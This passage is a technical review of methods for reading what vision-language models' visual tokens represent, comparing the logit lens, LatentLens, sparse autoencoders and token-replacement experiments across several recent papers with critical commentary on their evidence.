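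For two other objects in the same figure, "hat" and "bowl" were already the top words in the earliest layers, and "red" and "glass" followed in later layers. This suggests that patches don't always turn into words halfway up the model.

In a larger measurement in the same paper, Veikherman and colleagues also found no fixed depth. They trained a small classifier on the scores from each layer to detect whether an object or attribute was present. Detection generally improved toward the upper layers. But in Qwen2.5-VL, materials were easy to detect in early layers, while colours and objects became much easier to detect only near the last layer. In LLaVA, object detection improved more gradually.

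Their scores use a word's rank, which is one plus the number of vocabulary tokens with a higher logit. To test whether a car is yellow, they calculate the share of other colour words that rank below "yellow" for the car's visual tokens. "Yellow" could be 3,000th in the whole vocabulary and still get a perfect score if all the other colour words ranked lower.

The rank method worked much better than using a word's probability. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a true case scores higher than a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. For colours in LLaVA, the rank method had an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.79 for a method that takes the word's highest probability across the object's patches and all layers. Linear classifiers trained on the hidden states reached 0.93. The rank method also keeps a separate score for each layer, which probably accounts for part of its advantage over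 the probability method. Still, the result suggests that the order of words far down the list contains a lot of information about the patch that a map showing only the top word leaves out.

### How often the top word names the object

Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer of LLaVA 1.5, using 170 COCO photographs with a fairly large labelled object. For each image, they found the layer where the top word matched the object's class name for the most object patches. On average, this was layer 25.7 out of 33, and 23.7% of the object's patches matched there.

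The rate could be too high or too low as a measure of how readable the patches are. Choosing the best of 33 layers separately for each image raises it, but requiring the exact class name lowers it, because many readings were more specific than that name. For example, patches of a patterned sweater gave "swe", "diam" (presumably the start of "diamond") and "cross", and a child's face gave "look" and "gaz". In another image, the tokens for "year" and "month" were in Chinese and Korean. All of these could describe the image correctly and still count as misses if the class label is "person".

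For Qwen2-VL with 2 billion parameters, the rate was 6.5% on 253 images, and the best layer averaged 25.1 out of 29. Neo and colleagues describe this rate as a share of "the visual tokens", not of the object's patches, but they also say they used the same method, so the denominator is presumably the same. The denominator matters because objects of the size they chose cover only about 7–10% of a typical 640×480 photograph, so 6.5% of all visual tokens would mean that most of the object's patches decoded correctly.

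The words decoded at a patch can also come from other positions. In a picture of apples, number words appeared on background patches. When Neo and colleagues replaced those visual tokens with an average token at the input, the number words still appeared in later layers, so the language model must have produced them there using information from other positions. By contrast, Liao and colleagues' "5" for five apples was already present in the connector's output.

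An earlier study, *Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference* (Wei, Shi and Inoue, 2024), compared the decoded words with human captions instead of object labels. It used InstructBLIP and LLaVA 1.5 on 400 images each from the COCO and Winoground datasets. It measured recall, the share of caption words that also appeared among the decoded words. Recall rose from 0.1 to 0.39 between layers 10 and 32, then began to fall at about layer 33.

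Wei and colleagues interpret the middle layers as encoding the meaning of the image and the last layers as preparing the output. Similarity between image and text hidden states also fell in the last layers, which fits their account. If the models had 40 layers, as the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 does, the peak is at a similar relative depth to Neo and colleagues' best layer for LLaVA.

The recall figures are weaker evidence about individual patches. A caption word counts as recalled if it decodes from any patch, so "dog" could come from a patch of sky. With hundreds of visual tokens, there are also many chances to match common words such as "a" and "on". Wei and colleagues don't report the recall for mismatched captions, and without that baseline we can't rule out that some of the rise comes from the lens producing more ordinary English words at later layers, whatever the image shows.

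### The patch's content or the next word?

The main problem with interpreting these words is that the unembedding matrix is made to predict the next token. In the sentence "She put the plate on the table", the correct prediction at "plate" is "on", so a late-layer reading there shouldn't be "plate". Krojer and colleagues report the same kind of error for text printed in an image, where "couch" decoded to "potato".

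For a photograph of a plate, the two interpretations are harder to tell apart. "Plate" describes the patch, but it is also a likely next word if the model treats the patch as something it is about to name. This ambiguity has little effect on object maps because the word is correct either way. It matters more for words such as "on" or "and", which could be plausible continuations that don't describe the patch.

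The word fragments in Neo and colleagues' examples, such as "swe" and "diam", suggest that prediction plays some part. A model outputs these first pieces when it is about to write "sweater" or "diamond". If a hidden state represented a sweater without any connection to output, it isn't obvious why it would favour the first piece. But the vocabulary may have no single token for "sweater", and "swe" could be the closest match.

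Match rates for large objects can't show whether each patch's state represents its own content or that of the next patch to the right. If it represented the next patch, only the patches along a large object's edges would change, and most of the others would still decode to the right class. Small objects would be a better test, because a shift of one patch would move much of the map off the object. Printed phrases with predictable continuations would be better still, because the visible word and the next word are different.

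### Removing a shared text component

If the last layers mostly prepare output, many patches should decode to words that are likely in almost any sentence. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (May 2026), for example, patches decoded to commas and articles in late layers, but to object words after the researchers removed a component common to text.

To find that component, they computed vectors for captions from the training data and took their mean, m. They then used PCA to find the directions k₁, k₂, … in which the vectors vary most. For a visual token v, the corrected vector is

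v′ = v − Σⱼ ((v − m) · kⱼ) kⱼ,

where the sum runs over the top few directions. In their fine-tuning runs they removed two. The top directions were nearly the same for captions from different datasets, while the lower ones differed. This fits the idea that the top directions contain general features of text and not the subject of particular captions.

The published readings cover 11 patches from four images, and one patch still doesn't decode to a recognisable word after the correction. The researchers don't report how often the correction works on a random patch, but they do report task scores before and after removing the component, without retraining.

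| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B before | Qwen2.5-VL-7B after | LLaVA-1.5-7B before | LLaVA-1.5-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 87.3 | 88.4 | 82.8 | 83.8 |
| MMBench | 81.13 | 83.33 | 62.00 | 63.70 |
| Captions that mention an absent object | 35.24% | 29.80% | 52.80% | 45.60% |
| Objects in the image that the captions mention | 67.10% | 67.48% | 77.90% | 75.11% |

The scores changed, mostly by one or two points on the question benchmarks and by more on invented objects. LLaVA's captions also mentioned fewer of the objects that were present, which may explain part of its improvement. Qwen's captions didn't have this problem. The models could at least do without the component on these tasks, so it isn't what makes the visual tokens useful.

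The researchers blame over-alignment, in which training pushes visual tokens so close to text that general features of language obscure the visual detail. They tested only Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA 1.5, but they extend this criticism to AlignVLM, where Masry and colleagues found punctuation on white patches. A simpler explanation would also fit their results. The late layers may prepare every position to predict a next token, with commas and articles as the safest guesses. Subtracting the average hidden state of visual tokens, calculated without any captions, would help separate the two explanations. If the object words appeared just as clearly, the readings wouldn't support a specifically textual bias.

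They also trained linear classifiers to recognise 80 kinds of object from the hidden states, and accuracy improved at every layer after they removed the top text directions. Any linear classifier on the corrected vectors has an equivalent on the original ones that ignores the removed directions, so the improvement doesn't mean that the correction added information. If the researchers corrected the vectors only after the model had computed them, the improvement shows that the classifier was easier to fit. This reasonably suggests that the shared component makes the patches harder to read, but the language model may have been able to ignore it easily.

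### Training patches to keep their words

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki took a more direct approach and trained the model to make its patches readable. In *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), they add a Logit Lens Loss to ordinary fine-tuning. For a word w and a box around the matching object, the loss is

L = mean over patches inside the box of −log p(w) + mean over patches outside it of −log(1 − p(w)),

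where p(w) is the word's weight under the logit lens at the last layer. The total training loss is the ordinary loss plus 0.5 × L. A patch inside a cat's box therefore gets a lower loss if it decodes to "cat", and a patch outside gets a lower loss if it doesn't.

The effect on the hidden state is easy to calculate. With u_j for the unembedding vector of token j, the gradient of −log p(w) is

Σⱼ pⱼ u_j − u_w.

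Training moves the state toward the vector for w and away from the weighted average of all tokens' vectors. Ordinary training gives these last-layer states no signal, so even a small extra loss can change them a lot.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki found that adding the loss roughly tripled the ratio of a word's average weight inside the object's box to its average weight over the whole image. They also turned the maps into object outlines and scored how much these overlapped with the correct outlines on RefCOCO, a test of locating objects from descriptions.

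| Training | RefCOCO overlap | POPE | VQAv2 | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5, no further training | 59.4 | 86.23 | 78.8 | 62.0 |
| LLaVA 1.5, ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2 | 90.03 | 78.9 | 61.9 |
| LLaVA 1.5, with Logit Lens Loss | 67.8 | 92.40 | 79.0 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, no further training | 63.2 | 86.77 | 80.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, ordinary fine-tuning | 65.1 | 90.50 | 80.6 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, with Logit Lens Loss | 71.2 | 93.87 | 80.9 | 60.7 |

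The models for the POPE column were fine-tuned separately on questions of the same type. When Qwen2.5-VL was trained only on locating objects, it scored 87.90 on POPE with the loss and 86.30 without it, which suggests that the benefit carries over to a related task. But the runs with the loss also learned from boxes marking each object's location, in a way that ordinary fine-tuning didn't. These extra labels could have helped even if they had been used to train some other output.

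On the general question sets, VQAv2 and GQA, the loss added only 0.1 to 0.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning, so the original models could answer these questions almost as well even though their patches were much less readable. This is good evidence that a poor logit-lens map does not mean a model has lost the image's content.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki do treat it as such a sign. They argue that attention mixes visual tokens with text until the visual tokens lose their connection to the image, and that this makes the maps particularly poor in Qwen2.5-VL. The absence of any training signal at the last layer explains weak maps better than mixing does. When the image precedes the question, attention can't bring the question into the visual tokens, and copying information from a patch to a text position leaves the original in place. Qwen2.5-VL's maps also had a higher overlap score than LLaVA's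 before any further training, 63.2 against 59.4.

### Does trained readability tell us about other models?

The Logit Lens Loss determines how dense a patch's distribution should be. For a single word, −log p(w) is lowest when that word has all the probability, so the ideal distribution is one-hot. If the label has three words, such as "woman", "blue" and "shirt", the loss averages over them, and the ideal distribution gives each a third. Because probabilities sum to one, giving "cat" all the probability leaves none for related words like "kitten", although Esmaeilkhani and Latecki write that the loss doesn't suppress such words. A sparse distribution in a model trained with this loss therefore reflects the labels. It can't show that patches are naturally sparse, or that a patch of fur contains nothing except "cat".

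Patches can also become readable through training that doesn't reward readability. In *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a small adapter that changes LLaVA 1.5's visual tokens to help with rare objects in driving scenes. They kept the language model frozen and trained the adapter to produce correct answers while staying close to the original tokens. With the adapter alone, the average score on questions about marked objects rose from 46.5 to 70.2 on a scale of 1 to 100. In their example of a bus, the patches also decoded to "bus" more clearly.

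The language model didn't change, so it can't have learned a new way of reading the patches. This makes the example more relevant to ordinary models than the Logit Lens Loss is. However, the adapter adds information from vectors that Hu and colleagues built from pictures and names of object classes, so some of the readability may come from those names. The bus is also only one example, which isn't enough to show that better answers and clearer words usually occur together.

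Evidence about models without such training has to come from those models themselves, such as the 23.7% match rate for LLaVA 1.5. Training for readability can show how easily a model learns to put words on its patches. To interpret that result, it would help to also train with the labels consistently swapped, so that cats must decode to "invoice" and dogs to "Tuesday". If the model learned the swapped labels just as quickly and still answered questions well, then the loss could attach almost any word to a patch, and a readable map would mainly show what the developers had trained the model to display. If the correct words were much easier to learn, the model probably already represented the patches in a way close to those words before this training.

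## Comparison with words in context and with learned features

The embedding and unembedding matrices each have one vector per token, so neither distinguishes "stories" meaning tales from "stories" meaning the floors of a building. The language model's hidden states for the word differ between the two uses. LatentLens (Krojer et al., ICML 2026) compares visual tokens with these hidden states. In one example, a visual token from an image of a building matched "stories" in a phrase about a building with many stories.

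### How LatentLens works

1. Krojer and colleagues took 2.99 million short phrases from Visual Genome, a dataset of descriptions of regions in photographs. A typical phrase is "the door of a pickup truck".
2. They ran each phrase through the language model and stored the hidden states of its words at eight layers. For a 32-layer model, these are layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24, 30 and 31. They kept at most 20 states per vocabulary token at each layer.
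3. To read a visual token, they take its hidden state at any layer and calculate its cosine similarity with every stored state from all eight layers.
4. The reading is the five most similar words, each with the phrase it came from.

In "stone tower with gold clocks", the state at "clocks" can include information from the four words before it. A visual token close to that state matches gold clocks on a stone tower, while the vocabulary row for "clocks" would fit an alarm clock equally well. Later words don't affect the state, so in "clocks on a stone tower" the state at "clocks" would contain nothing about the tower.

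Krojer and colleagues checked 50 random examples that their automated judge had accepted. The earlier words improved the description in 64% of them, made no difference in 28% and misled in 8%.

LatentLens can show whether a visual token has recognisable content that the two older methods miss, but it can't measure how dense the token is because it produces similarities rather than a distribution.

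### Fifteen models and an automated judge

Krojer and colleagues paired three frozen language models (OLMo, Qwen2 and Llama 3) with three frozen vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2), and trained a connector for each pair for 12,000 steps on long image captions. They tested these nine pairs and six ready-made models. In most of the ready-made models, the developers had trained the language model on images too.

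For each model, layer and method, they sampled 100 patches from 100 images. The judge, GPT-5, received the image with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, a close-up of the box, and the five words. It marked a word as concrete if it named something visible in the box, abstract if it named a related idea, and global if it named something elsewhere in the image. A visual token counted as interpretable if at least one word fit any of these types. The judge didn't receive the phrases, because full sentences led it to find far-fetched connections.

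To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with it in 84.4%. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for lucky agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. They report a kappa of 0.68, which implies that chance alone would give agreement in about half the cases. That is a decent result for a subjective task. But they give one figure for all three methods together, so it's unclear whether the judge was more lenient with one method's words than with another's.

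On average across all 15 models and the layers tested, the judge accepted 68% of visual tokens with LatentLens, 32% with nearest embeddings and 24% with the logit lens. The LatentLens figures vary a lot between models.

| Models | Interpretable with LatentLens |
|---|---|
| Nine trained for the comparison | mostly 60–85% at each layer |
| Molmo-7B-D | 86% on average |
| Molmo-72B | 78% on average |
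| Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55–62% on average |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 33–35% on average |

In the ready-made models, the older methods typically averaged 11–35%, although nearest embeddings reached 70% on Molmo-72B.

The 24% average slightly understates the logit lens's performance, because the method suits layers near the output. Its score stayed below 25% in the early layers of all nine trained models but reached 60–80% at layers 24 and 30 with OLMo, about as high as LatentLens. Three of the nine pairings didn't show this late rise.

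Krojer and colleagues also tried the tuned lens, which applies a learned correction for each layer before the unembedding matrix. They selected the three pairings with the lowest logit-lens scores and the one with the highest.

| Pairing | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 and DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2 and SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
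| OLMo and CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |

The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output at the same position. Ordinary training gives that output no meaning for a visual token, so the lens probably has a poor target there.

### Does the encoder need to learn from text?

Llama 3 paired with DINOv2, the encoder trained without text, has the highest LatentLens score in the table. The DINOv2 models also produced the worst captions, so a high share of interpretable patches doesn't imply a good description of the image.

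The connector did learn from captions, and this seems to matter more. Krojer and colleagues retrained the connector between CLIP and OLMo to answer whether a named object was at the top or bottom of the image. The share of interpretable visual tokens fell from 72.3% to about 38%, and none of the five nearest words matched those from the caption-trained model.

Other changes had little effect on the share. Using a linear connector lowered it by 0.2 points, training on only the first sentence of each caption lowered it by 2.5, and letting the language model's weights change raised it by 5.5. But changing only the random seed replaced about half of the five nearest words, usually with similar ones, so the general subject of a reading is more reliable than the exact words.

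### Five tries and no shuffled baseline

Getting one match among five words is easier than it sounds. If an unrelated word has probability q of fitting a patch, and the five words are independent, the chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − q)⁵.

If q is 10%, this is 41%. Real lists often contain near-synonyms, which succeed or fail together, so the effect is probably smaller. Even so, a score of 68% requires only 13.6% of all the listed words to fit.

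The judge's instructions are also lenient, allowing an abstract match for anything "semantically related to the region or the whole image context". The most frequent abstract matches were "foreground" and "background", which fit almost any photograph. Concrete words made up 65% of the matches in one breakdown, so a stricter rule would lower the scores but keep most of the matches.

LatentLens also has an advantage in its word list. All its candidates come from descriptions of photographs, while the older methods choose from the whole vocabulary, which includes pieces of computer code such as "UnitOfWork", the logit lens's result for one patch. Krojer and colleagues also completed word fragments for LatentLens, such as turning "elf" into "belfry", but a bare vocabulary token can't be completed this way. Some of the gap between 68% and 32% probably comes from these differences. Restricting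 the older methods to the 26,862 tokens that occur in the stored phrases would help show how much.

Krojer and colleagues don't report a shuffled baseline, in which the judge would receive words from a different image. They do report that LatentLens scored 11.7% when the connector had trained for only 100 steps, which they call near-random. Those words came from the same captions and went to the same judge, so the captions and a lenient judge can't alone explain the 68% score. But a barely trained connector may produce outputs closest to unusual words that seldom fit any photograph, in which case 11.7% would be too low a baseline.

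The model trained to answer "top" or "bottom" suggests a higher baseline. A few generic words, such as "upper", "background" and "outside", were accepted as matches for about 38% of its patches. This isn't pure chance either, since the model had learned about position and "upper" may have been correct. Still, the 33–35% for the two larger models isn't convincing evidence that their patches match words in context. The 60–85% in the nine trained models is well above 38%.

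Patches may have readable content even when the LatentLens score is low. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) found another way to read the patches. An attention layer has many heads, which copy different information between positions. The researchers identified the 10% of heads that contribute most when a model transcribes a printed word. They then calculated what those heads would output if they all attended to one hidden state, and applied the logit lens to the sum of those outputs.

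Both methods were tested with the same judge on one patch from each of 100 images, at six layers per model. This method scored 40.5 points higher than LatentLens on LLaVA-NeXT-34B and about the same on three other models. Much of LLaVA-NeXT-34B's low score with LatentLens therefore comes from LatentLens rather than from the visual tokens.

Unlike LatentLens, this method produces a distribution over the vocabulary. In one image, the patch that gave "orange" the highest weight contained an orange, but the weight was only 0.05. A patch's distribution can evidently include a clear word in the right location even when most of the weight is on other tokens.

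### Visual tokens at the input resemble text from the middle layers

LatentLens compares each visual token with text from eight layers, so Krojer and colleagues could check which layer supplied the best matches. With OLMo and SigLIP, most of the best matches for visual tokens at the input came from layer 8 rather than the first layers. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, most came from layer 16, whichever layer the visual token was taken from. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap and also found it in all six ready-made models, although in Qwen2-VL the jump was only to layer 4.

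These layer numbers are approximate because the collection has no states between layers 4 and 8 or between layers 8 and 16. It also leaves out the input embeddings, but it does include layers 1 and 2, and the visual tokens usually matched later layers better than those.

Krojer and colleagues suggest that visual tokens already carry context when they enter the language model, because the vision encoder has mixed information across the image, much as the first layers of a language model mix information across a sentence. As support, they measure how far tokens move from their starting direction. By layer 4, a text token's cosine similarity with its own input embedding was often below 0.4. For visual tokens in the nine trained models, it often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers.

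The second finding may have a simpler cause. Visual tokens were often 10 to 100 times as long as text tokens, and each layer adds an update to the existing vector. If an update of length 10 is added at right angles to a vector of length 100, the result still has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the original, compared with 0.10 for a vector of length 1. A long vector therefore barely changes direction, whatever it represents. Length can't explain why the best matches come from the middle layers, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length.

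A component common to all middle-layer states might explain that. If it pointed in roughly the same direction as visual tokens in general, layer 16 would provide the best matches for almost any image, as it did for Qwen2 with SigLIP. Krojer and colleagues found no systematic sign that a few dominant dimensions were responsible. But a shared direction spread over many dimensions could have the same effect. Subtracting each layer's average state before the comparison would test for it.

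If the Mid-Layer Leap is real, nearest-embedding readings compare visual tokens with text from the wrong depth, because they use input embeddings. This would explain why fewer than 20% of visual tokens in the Qwen2 models had fitting words by that method, while 74.3% did with LatentLens for Qwen2 and SigLIP. The low figure would then be weak evidence that the visual tokens lack describable content.

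Context could also explain part of the density. The hidden state of "clocks" at layer 8 already includes information about the tower and the gold, so no single row of the embedding matrix represents it, and approximating it would probably take many rows. A visual token at the input may need many rows for the same reason. If layer-8 text states were as hard to approximate with a few word embeddings as visual tokens are, the density would be due more to context than to images.

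ALIGN's visual tokens must lie in the convex hull of the input embeddings, while those from ordinary connectors seem to be closer to text representations from deeper layers. ALIGN's good benchmark scores suggest that a language model can learn to use either kind of vector.

### One colour per patch

Before developing LatentLens, Krojer and colleagues had a different theory about why visual tokens aren't close to word embeddings. They thought this was because objects in photographs cover many patches and patches contain several things. To test this, they made images out of plain coloured squares, so that each visual token had one obvious word, and trained a model to list the colours in order, for example "red blue red pink".

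Few of the nearest embeddings were colour words, and there were fewer meaningful matches than for photographs. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, because if a mixture of contents were the main obstacle, removing it should have made the patches easier to read.

The experiment is weak evidence because it appears in an appendix about the history of the project, without figures or details of how well the model did the task. The appendix also describes the result in terms of the embedding matrix. LatentLens might find colour words in the same visual tokens.

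The result fits the top-or-bottom experiment. A model that has to output only a few different words can succeed with any vectors that its later layers can tell apart, so training does little to push the vectors for a red square toward "red". A model trained to write long captions has to use much more of what the language model has learned, and vectors similar to ordinary text states may be the easiest way to do so. On this account, patches become readable because the training task requires a wide range of language, and simplifying the image doesn't help.

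### Sparse autoencoders

A hidden state can also be built from a list of parts other than a vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained separately from the language model, learns a large set of vectors called features and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Many features correspond to a recognisable subject, such as birds.

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. For a hidden state x, the encoder calculates the feature strengths

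z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the state as

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The matrices W and the vectors b are learned, and z typically has 10 to 100 times as many entries as x. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises active features, so most of the zᵢ end up at zero. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

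Venhoff and colleagues used one autoencoder for each layer of Gemma 2. These had already been trained on the model's internal states for text. The features they had learned still described Gemma's states after the training on images, because Gemma's weights had stayed frozen.

Using 5,000 examples, they calculated each layer's squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over the visual tokens, and the share of features that were active. They compared the results with a text-only version, in which the prompt gave the relevant information in words. On another 1,000 examples, they removed very common features, took the three most active remaining ones across the whole image, and asked GPT-4o whether any of these features' labels matched something in the picture.

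In the early layers, visual tokens had high errors and activated many more features than text did. The error, the share of active features and the rate of matching labels all converged around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that visual tokens are misaligned with the language model's features in early layers and fully mapped onto them later.

This result is compatible with LatentLens, which finds fitting words at the input, because each autoencoder describes text at its own layer. If a visual token at layer 1 resembles text from layer 8 or 16, the layer-1 autoencoder has learned the wrong features for it, but LatentLens can find the match because it searches all eight stored layers. However, layer 18 of 26 is rather later than the middle layers that Krojer and colleagues found in other models.

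Vector length may also have inflated the early errors. If a visual token is ten times as long as a text token and the autoencoder misses the same proportion of each, the visual token's squared error is 100 times as large. Longer vectors can also push more features above zero. Dividing the error by ‖x‖², or first rescaling visual tokens to the length of text tokens, would separate the effect of length from that of content.

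### Sparse over features, dense over words

Kravets and colleagues repeated the measurements with three language models. Both sizes of Gemma 2 showed the same late convergence. In Llama 3.1 8B, visual tokens activated many features and had high errors at every layer, and the feature labels rarely matched the image.

Krojer and colleagues got very different results with the closely related Llama 3, finding fitting words in context for 62.3% of visual tokens with SigLIP and 77.4% with DINOv2. The comparison isn't exact because the connectors differed. Krojer and colleagues also found that visual token vectors were far longer with Llama 3 than with OLMo, with some above 100,000 compared with a maximum of about 1,000. Vectors that long would tend to give high squared errors and many active features even if their directions were meaningful, so the failure to converge in Llama 3.1 is weak evidence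 that its visual tokens lack language-like content.

Kravets and colleagues then trained connectors with the autoencoders' reconstruction error as an extra loss. Visual tokens became sparse from the first layer, and the rate of matching labels roughly tripled with Gemma 2 2B and DINOv2. On the GQA image questions, the score with DINOv2 fell from 43.5% to 42.1% for Gemma 2 2B but rose from 41.0% to 51.6% for Llama. Because the extra loss is a plain squared error, the connector could reduce it partly by producing shorter vectors, and the shorter vectors may themselves have improved the results.

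When Gemma 2 2B was used with this loss, the visual token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay inside the object's box in 92.7% of cases with DINOv2 but only 20.1% with CLIP. A correct label for something in the image can therefore be a poor description of the patch it came from, particularly with CLIP.

A visual token can be both dense over words and sparse over features. Suppose one feature's vector is the average of the embeddings of 500 animal names, and a visual token equals that vector. The token has one active feature, which a researcher might label "animals". Written as an even mixture of words, the token has a weight of 0.002 on each name, so its effective number of words is 500. Other weights could give the same vector, but if the names are different enough, no short list of words will describe the vector well.

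ALIGN's dense average might reflect this, since features that don't correspond to single words could still describe a patch compactly. No one has published measurements of both kinds of density for the same visual tokens. Venhoff and colleagues didn't measure vocabulary distributions, and Masry and colleagues didn't use a sparse autoencoder.

Features learned from images as well as text may be more suitable for such a test. *Line of Sight* (2025) trained autoencoders on a vision-language model's own states and replaced all its visual tokens at a given layer with the reconstructions. Accuracy on three sets of visual questions fell only slightly, so a sparse combination of features kept most of what the model needed to answer them. Replacing the text tokens as well reduced accuracy to near chance. The researchers attribute this to training the autoencoders on captioning data that was simpler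 than the test questions.

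## Interventions: whether the model uses what a reading names

Suppose a visual token consists of two numbers, and the later layers compute the answer from only the second. A researcher might find that the first number tracks the object's colour perfectly and read "red" from it, but setting that number to zero would leave the answer unchanged. Real models come close to this at the last layer, where the logit lens often finds a fitting word in a state that the answer doesn't depend on.

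To find out whether the model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change it and check whether the answer changes too. This test can produce both false positives and false negatives. If the researcher replaces a visual token with zeros, the language model receives a vector unlike anything from its training, and it may fail because the input is strange rather than because information is missing. If the model stores the same fact in several places, deleting one copy may change nothing, even though the model normally uses it.

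The size of the intervention also matters. Replacing a whole visual token removes the object's word along with everything else in the vector, so a wrong answer shows that the model needed something at that position, which may not be the word.

### Replacing an object's visual tokens

Neo and colleagues replaced the visual tokens of one object and checked whether LLaVA 1.5 could still identify it. They chose simple photographs in which a single target object filled about 2–4% of the image. They also covered the target with noise and dropped every image in which the model still named it, since the model was evidently inferring it from the surroundings.

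To avoid strange inputs, the researchers used the average visual token from 50,000 ImageNet photographs as the replacement. They also wanted it to preserve the unusual length of visual token vectors. It can't do so completely, because the average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than their average length. For example, two vectors of length 10 at right angles have an average of length 7.1.

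The table gives the share of initially correct identifications that became wrong. The model had to describe the image, answer "Is there a [object] in this image?", or answer an open question such as "What is on the bed?". The token counts are averages for the first two tasks.

| Visual tokens replaced | Number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
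| Object and a one-token border | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Object and a two-token border | 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Highest-ranked by gradients | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 250 | 24% | 0% | 17% |
| Unusually long | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

The abstract's figure of "over 70%" applies only when the border is included. Without the border, the model still mentioned the object in two thirds of the descriptions. The vision encoder mixes information between patches, so the neighbouring tokens probably contain enough information about the object for the model to identify it.

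The controls are good. Replacing 40 random tokens with the average token did almost nothing, so the average token isn't harmful in itself. Replacing the 40 tokens chosen by the gradient method, which estimates how much each visual token contributes to the answer "yes", did less damage than replacing the roughly 33 tokens of the object and its border. Earlier work suggested that background tokens with unusually large norms might store information about the whole image, but the model barely relied on them here. Because the random tokens were scattered and the object's tokens form a block, it would also help to replace an equally large block elsewhere in the image, to test whether a patch of identical tokens causes trouble wherever it is.

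The sample for LLaVA 1.5 seems to be small. The filtered dataset has 4,318 images, but every percentage that Neo and colleagues report for the model's descriptions and yes/no answers matches a whole number out of 39, or out of 41 for the random tokens. If that is the sample size, 72% is 28 images out of 39, with a margin of about 14 points either way. Results from LLaVA-Phi, a similar model built on a different language model, also support the finding. Replacing the object and a one-token border made 83% of its descriptions and 86% of its yes/no answers wrong, and the yes/no percentages fit a sample of 488.

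These experiments show that the model needs the visual tokens in and around the object, but not that it needs the words a lens decodes from them. Neo and colleagues came closer to testing this when they replaced the input visual tokens that gave number words on the background of the apple picture. The model's description didn't change, but the number words still appeared, so the result doesn't show whether the model uses them. Testing that would require editing the later layers where the words appear.

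### Where the answer picks up the object

Neo and colleagues also blocked attention between chosen positions, which leaves the visual tokens intact but stops attention from moving information between those positions. They set the relevant attention scores to minus infinity, so that the weights after the softmax are zero. For the open questions, they began the model's reply with "It is a" and measured how often the next word was still right, relative to the unblocked model.

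| Attention blocked to the final position from | Layers 1–10 | Layers 5–14 | Layers 11–20 | Layers 15–24 | Layers 21–31 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and one-token border | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| All other visual tokens | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The final position seems to receive information about the rest of the image in the early layers and information about the object mostly from the middle layers onward. LLaVA-Phi showed a similar pattern. Blocking attention from the other visual tokens to the bottom row of the image had no effect at any depth, which counts against an earlier suggestion that the model first gathers a summary of the image in that row.

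Neo and colleagues conclude that the model extracts object information directly from the object's visual tokens. It clearly extracts some this way, but the direct route may not be the main one. When they blocked that route at every layer, the model kept 67% of its correct answers, compared with only 13% when they replaced the same visual tokens. Much of the information must therefore reach the final position indirectly, probably through the words of the question, which come after the image and can attend to it. Blocking attention from the object to the question as well would test this.

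Under the logit lens, the object's patches matched its name best at around layer 26, but blocking had its largest effect in layers 15–24. The comparison is rough because the windows are wide and overlap, but it suggests that the model picks up much of what it needs before the patches are most readable.

### Subtracting a word from every patch

A more specific intervention removes only one word's direction from the visual tokens. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024) used this in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* to stop models from mentioning objects that aren't in the image.

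They first use the logit lens to measure the model's internal confidence in each object, defined as the highest probability the lens gives the object's name at any patch and any layer. On 5,000 COCO photographs, this confidence was higher for objects in the picture than for absent ones, in both LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP. Using it to detect invented objects improved mean average precision, a measure of how well a ranking separates true cases from false ones, by 22.45% in one model and 47.17% in the other.

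A maximum over hundreds of patches and dozens of layers is fragile because one stray patch can set it. Veikherman and colleagues tested it on the harder task of distinguishing an object's region from the rest of the image. The AUC was close to chance, at 0.53 for LLaVA 1.6 and 0.58 for Qwen2.5-VL. The score may therefore help determine whether an object is in the image, but it doesn't reliably show where the object is.

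The editing step, ProjectAway, needs a vector for the object. Jiang and colleagues run the object's name through the language model as text and take the hidden state of its last token, t, at a chosen layer. They then change every visual token k that has a positive dot product with t:

k′ = k − α (k · t / ‖t‖²) t.

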